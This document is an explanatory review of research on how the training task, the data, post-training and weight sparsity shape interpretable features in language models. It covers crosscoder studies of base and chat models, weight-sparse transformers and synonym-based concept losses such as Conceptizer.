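A trained network depends on its training task, text, architecture, amount of training and often post-training. To show that the task causes a feature, researchers would have to change the task and keep everything else the same. Each comparison requires training a new model, and most of the available evidence comes from models that differ in several of these factors at once.

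### Other training tasks

Next-token prediction is not necessary for readable features, since networks that learn from other tasks have them too. BERT learns to fill in missing words, and in the study by Shani and Soffer's group its vectors matched human ratings of typicality better than most next-token models' vectors did. InceptionV1 learned to label photographs, yet it has a neuron for a V shape, which was not one of its labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds single-meaning units in networks that combine images and text. It scores the units using a separate image network, and two different scoring networks gave very similar patterns.

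The theory isn't specific to next-token prediction either, because the latent-variable argument doesn't require the predicted token to come after the context. The token could equally be a word missing from the middle of a sentence, and in the simulation by Liu and Gong's group, the network filled in a missing value. If the theorem holds, it applies to text prediction in general.

These results don't show which task produces the more interpretable network. BERT and Llama differ in their text, size and architecture as well as their task, and InceptionV1 differs from both even more. A fairer test would be to train two transformers of the same size on the same text, one to predict the next token and one to fill in gaps, and then examine both with the same tools. Even then, the next-token model would get more training from the same text, because it learns from every position, while the gap-filling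 model learns only from the words that researchers hide.

### The text

For some concepts, the text contains so much of the structure that the training task hardly matters. Nava and Wyart computed word2vec vectors directly, by counting which words occur near each other and taking the 2,048 leading eigenvectors of the resulting table. These vectors separated animals from plants, even though the method involved no prediction, neural network, loss function or gradual training.

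Word counts explain less about concepts that depend on context. They give "bank" a single vector, while a network that predicts text has to distinguish the financial meaning from the river meaning in each sentence.

The taxi experiment by Vafa and Chen's group comes closest to a test that changes only the data. All the models were trained on next-token prediction, but the one trained on random walks did much better on the map tests than the one trained on shortest paths.

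The training data doesn't have to come from people. Othello-GPT learned the board from random legal moves, and Shai's group found correct beliefs in networks trained on the output of a random process. In these sequences, as in ordinary text, something unobserved affects the tokens to come. In a film review, for example, it could be the reviewer's opinion of the film.

### When features appear

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. A feature present in a checkpoint from before post-training can't be a result of post-training. For example, Zhou found that models track "the second fact" in a list, and this organisation was already present early in the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. A feature can also change while the task stays the same, as Cammarata's neuron did when it went from responding to "iy" to responding to "do it yourself".

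A feature present at one checkpoint may not last. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, representations first grouped examples by shared colour or shape and later only by the exact answer. The timing also varied by layer. Grouping by answer was generally strongest near the output, while the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. Someone who examined only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the concept of "red".

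Checkpoints are most useful for ruling out post-training as the cause of interpretable concepts, and for comparing a trained network with its own random initialization. They can't fully separate the effect of longer training from that of more data, because a later checkpoint has usually had more weight updates and processed more text. They also can't show what training on another objective would have produced.

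### What post-training adds

A base model and the chat model made from it offer a more direct comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the two versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads both models at once. For each piece of text, it computes a single list of feature values f and rebuilds both models' representations from it:

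ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Each feature has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. If the base direction has zero length and the chat direction does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. A 2024 study by Lindsey and colleagues found many such features and suggested that post-training had introduced them.

The sparsity penalty alone can make a feature look new in the chat model when the base model already had it. The older kind of crosscoder penalises each feature in proportion to f × (length of its base direction + length of its chat direction), where f is the feature's activation. Suppose a feature with f = 1 has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. For the chat model, the crosscoder minimises (2 − d)² + 0.8d, which gives a length of 1.6.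 For the base model, it minimises (0.4 − d)² + 0.8d, which gives a length of 0. The feature then appears to be absent from the base model, although it is present there at a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

The older penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty, and a base-only copy and a chat-only copy with a length of 1 each together add 2 as well.

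Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature helped to explain the base model's representations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the older crosscoder were artefacts. A newer design largely avoided the problem. It limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their size, so one shared feature counts less towards the limit than two copies would.

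The older crosscoder's artefacts included 109 pairs, each with a base-only and a chat-only feature that had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. In those cases, post-training seems to have kept the concept but changed when the model uses it, much as Anthropic's researchers found for words about grief.

The chat-only features from the newer crosscoder were mostly about conversation, such as refusing a request, false statements by the user, jokes, and how long an answer the user wanted. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" but weakly to "When are people scared?" Another responded to a hostile remark about French people but not to a question about building a bomb, so it covered something narrower than harmful requests in general. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that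 divide a chat into turns.

These features also affected what the chat model wrote. The researchers added sets of chat-only features to the base model's representation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. For the opening words of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Over complete answers, adding every feature in the crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder misses a good deal of what post-training does.

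It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. The newer design favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is learned ahead of a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0. There could therefore be more new concepts than it seems. Still, the study's examples are about the assistant and its user, so they are no reason to think that concepts such as tense or sentiment come from post-training. The sentiment direction in Pythia, a base model, is direct evidence that sentiment doesn't come from post-training.

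### The same task in a sparser network

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found that networks that predict equally well can differ greatly in how readable they are, which suggests that next-token prediction alone doesn't determine readability. They trained transformers on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss, but after every training step they set all except the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

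The earlier example of tense and sentiment helps explain why limiting a network's connections might make it more readable. If one number in the representation holds tense, a neuron can read it through a single connection. If the two concepts are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each number mixes them, the neuron needs two connections. The loss is the same in both cases, so ordinary training does not directly favor the readable version, but a strict limit on the number of connections does.

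The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well enough with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with a comparable loss on the training text.

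The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close nested lists with too few brackets when they tested it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the readable circuit had also exposed a weakness in ordinary networks.

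They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their representations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The dense model evidently had the same information in a form that was harder to find. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual outcome of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

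Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt that they will ever match the leading models. In a model of a given size, removing more of the weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Some parts still serve several functions, especially in the circuits for harder tasks.

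Circuits for 20 hand-picked tasks don't show how much of the whole network is readable. To address this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights on general text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, these places were around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

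Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. The researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, and the loss falls to 2.002, which undoes 80% of the increase. When they restore it only where the rule does not apply, the loss is 2.009, which undoes 10%. A weight passes if the first restoration undoes at least 75% of the increase, the second undoes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules such as "always".

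| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably pass on new text (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense counterpart, same stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable short rule about sixfold, but around 90% of the sparse model's remaining weights still had none. The test is also somewhat unfair to dense models, which spread their computation over many more weights. Fewer single weights therefore have a measurable effect, and a concept could be readable as a direction even if no single weight is readable.

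### Giving credit for synonyms

Sparsity doesn't change the training objective, but some researchers have changed it because cross-entropy gives no credit for a word that means the same as the right one. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gives the example of a text that recommends "sun safety". After "sun", the model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Training raises the score of "safety", with a slope of size 0.68 (as described at the start of the report). It lowers the score of "protection", with a slope of size 0.32, just as it would for an unrelated word with the same probability.

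This is less of a defect than it sounds, because other texts say "sun protection", and training on them has the opposite effect. Over many examples, training moves the model towards the true frequencies, in which both words can be common. The experiment supports this, since after 50,000 further steps of ordinary next-token training, the model gave "protection" a probability of 38.55% in the same context.

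*Beyond Tokens* (2026) gave credit for nouns with the same or a more general meaning, either by adding sentences with the alternatives to the training data or by changing the loss. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, extended the idea to verbs and adjectives. Their loss adds up the probabilities of all the words in a set of synonyms T:

concept loss = −ln Σ p(t | x), where the sum runs over every t in T.

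The probabilities of "safety" and "protection" sum to 0.64, so the loss is 0.45, compared with 1.14 for "safety" alone. Training now raises both words' scores equally, with a gradient of magnitude 0.18 on each.

They applied this to nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The additional training was short, at five passes over about two million tokens of web text. They took the synonyms from each model's 100 most likely next words and filtered them either by vector similarity or by prompting the chat version of the same model.

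The researchers measured agreement with people by averaging each sentence's last-layer representations and comparing the similarity of two sentences' averages with human ratings. The table gives rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for four of the nine models.

| Model | Original | More next-token training | Concept training | Random "synonyms" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 53.27 | 54.16 | 55.13 | 52.01 |
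| Llama 8B | 52.54 | 52.49 | 52.94 | 48.61 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 42.50 | 44.19 | 48.49 | 42.45 |
| Falcon 7B | 48.61 | 49.01 | 50.37 | 45.45 |

All nine models agreed with human ratings more after concept training than after the same amount of next-token training, but the gain was usually one or two points. Training on random sets of words made agreement worse, so the benefit came from the words' meanings and not from spreading probability over more words. Extra emphasis on nouns, verbs and adjectives didn't explain the gain either. When the researchers gave these words more weight in the ordinary next-token loss, the models predicted them better but agreed less with the human ratings than the concept-trained models did.

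Prediction was slightly worse overall, with perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) about one to two points higher than after ordinary next-token training. We should expect this because the loss doesn't depend on which synonym a writer chose, and a language model has to predict that choice.

Two details suggest that most of the knowledge was already in the base models. The synonyms were words to which the models already assigned high probability, and applying the new loss to just one word per text worked about as well as applying it to all of them. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models in a different way, on 50,000 sets of three sentences in which one follows from another and the third contradicts it. Agreement with people then rose to between 75 and 83 for every model, including those trained on random synonyms, and concept training no longer gave an advantage. The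 low scores in the table therefore partly reflect a crude way of measuring similarity in a base model, and not only a lack of concepts.

### Conceptizer

Zheng and Shani replaced each model's own synonyms with a fixed list of 9,061 concepts shared by every model. They collected up to 25 uses of each noun, verb and adjective from educational web pages. They took candidate synonyms from two language models and the WordNet database, and used a third language model to keep those that fit the sentence. They then grouped each word's synonyms into senses, and merged the senses of different words if they had at least two words in common and the shared words made up at least a third of the combined list. One of the resulting concepts includes "safety", "protection" and "security".

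During training, the method converts the probabilities of tokens into probabilities of concepts. A token that belongs to several concepts divides its probability equally among them:

p(c | x) = Σ p(v | x) / n(v), where the sum runs over every token v in concept c, and n(v) is the number of concepts that contain v.

The concept loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target q(c), which depends on the word in the text and its synonyms there:

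concept loss = −Σ q(c) ln p(c | x)

The total loss is the ordinary next-token loss, plus 0.6 times the concept loss, plus a term that keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones.

In the sun example, "safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22. Each word's 32% probability is split among its concepts, so "safety" contributes only 3.6% to the concept they share and "protection" only 1.5%. Other words bring the total to 5.2%, while the target is 68.7%. At the first step, the concept loss raises the score of the observed word, "safety", with a force of 0.19. It now also raises the score of the synonym, "protection", but with a force of only 0.02 because "protection" splits its probability among so many concepts. By the end of training, "protection" had reached 42.11%, compared with 38.55% under ordinary training.

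Zheng and Shani trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion weights with Conceptizer and compared each with the original model, with further next-token training and with random synonyms. Conceptizer did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons on science questions, and in 26 of 27 on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity. Its advantage over further next-token training was 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions and 0.5 to 1.0 on sentiment. The methods were about equal on tests of common sense. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because each Conceptizer model is used in three of them.

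The concepts were probably not responsible for these wins. The researchers tried a version that gave all the extra weight to the observed word and none to its synonyms, and it did about as well on the same tests. That version gave the synonyms less probability and had worse overall perplexity than Conceptizer, so the concepts did affect the predictions. Conceptizer predicted ordinary text slightly worse than next-token training did, with a perplexity of 19.31 against 17.85 when both were used on the smallest Llama model.

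The experiment provides little evidence about whether a different objective would give a network clearer internal concepts. All nine models had already been through post-training, and the concept loss applied to only about 0.2% of positions. Most of the tests measure the model's output, but the sentiment tests use a simple classifier trained on the last layer with 8 to 128 examples of each label. Sentiment became a little easier to decode from that layer. Nobody checked whether individual features had clearer meanings or whether the model used them differently.

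Treating concepts as sets of synonyms is also narrow, since it covers "safety" and "protection" but not past tense or the position of a taxi. Both methods also apply the concept loss only to single-token words. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses concepts that span several tokens by training models to predict more than one token at a time. According to the paper, ordinary next-token models already learn such concepts to some extent.

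Other projects use prediction targets further removed from words. As Zheng and Shani describe them, Large Concept Models (2024) represent each sentence as a vector and predict the vector of the next sentence, while CoCoMix (2026) trains a model to predict features from a sparse autoencoder and mixes them into its internal representations. Neither kind of unit is guaranteed to be interpretable. A sentence vector is a list of numbers like any other, and an autoencoder's features can have the same gaps and odd boundaries whether researchers use them to train a model or to inspect a finished one.
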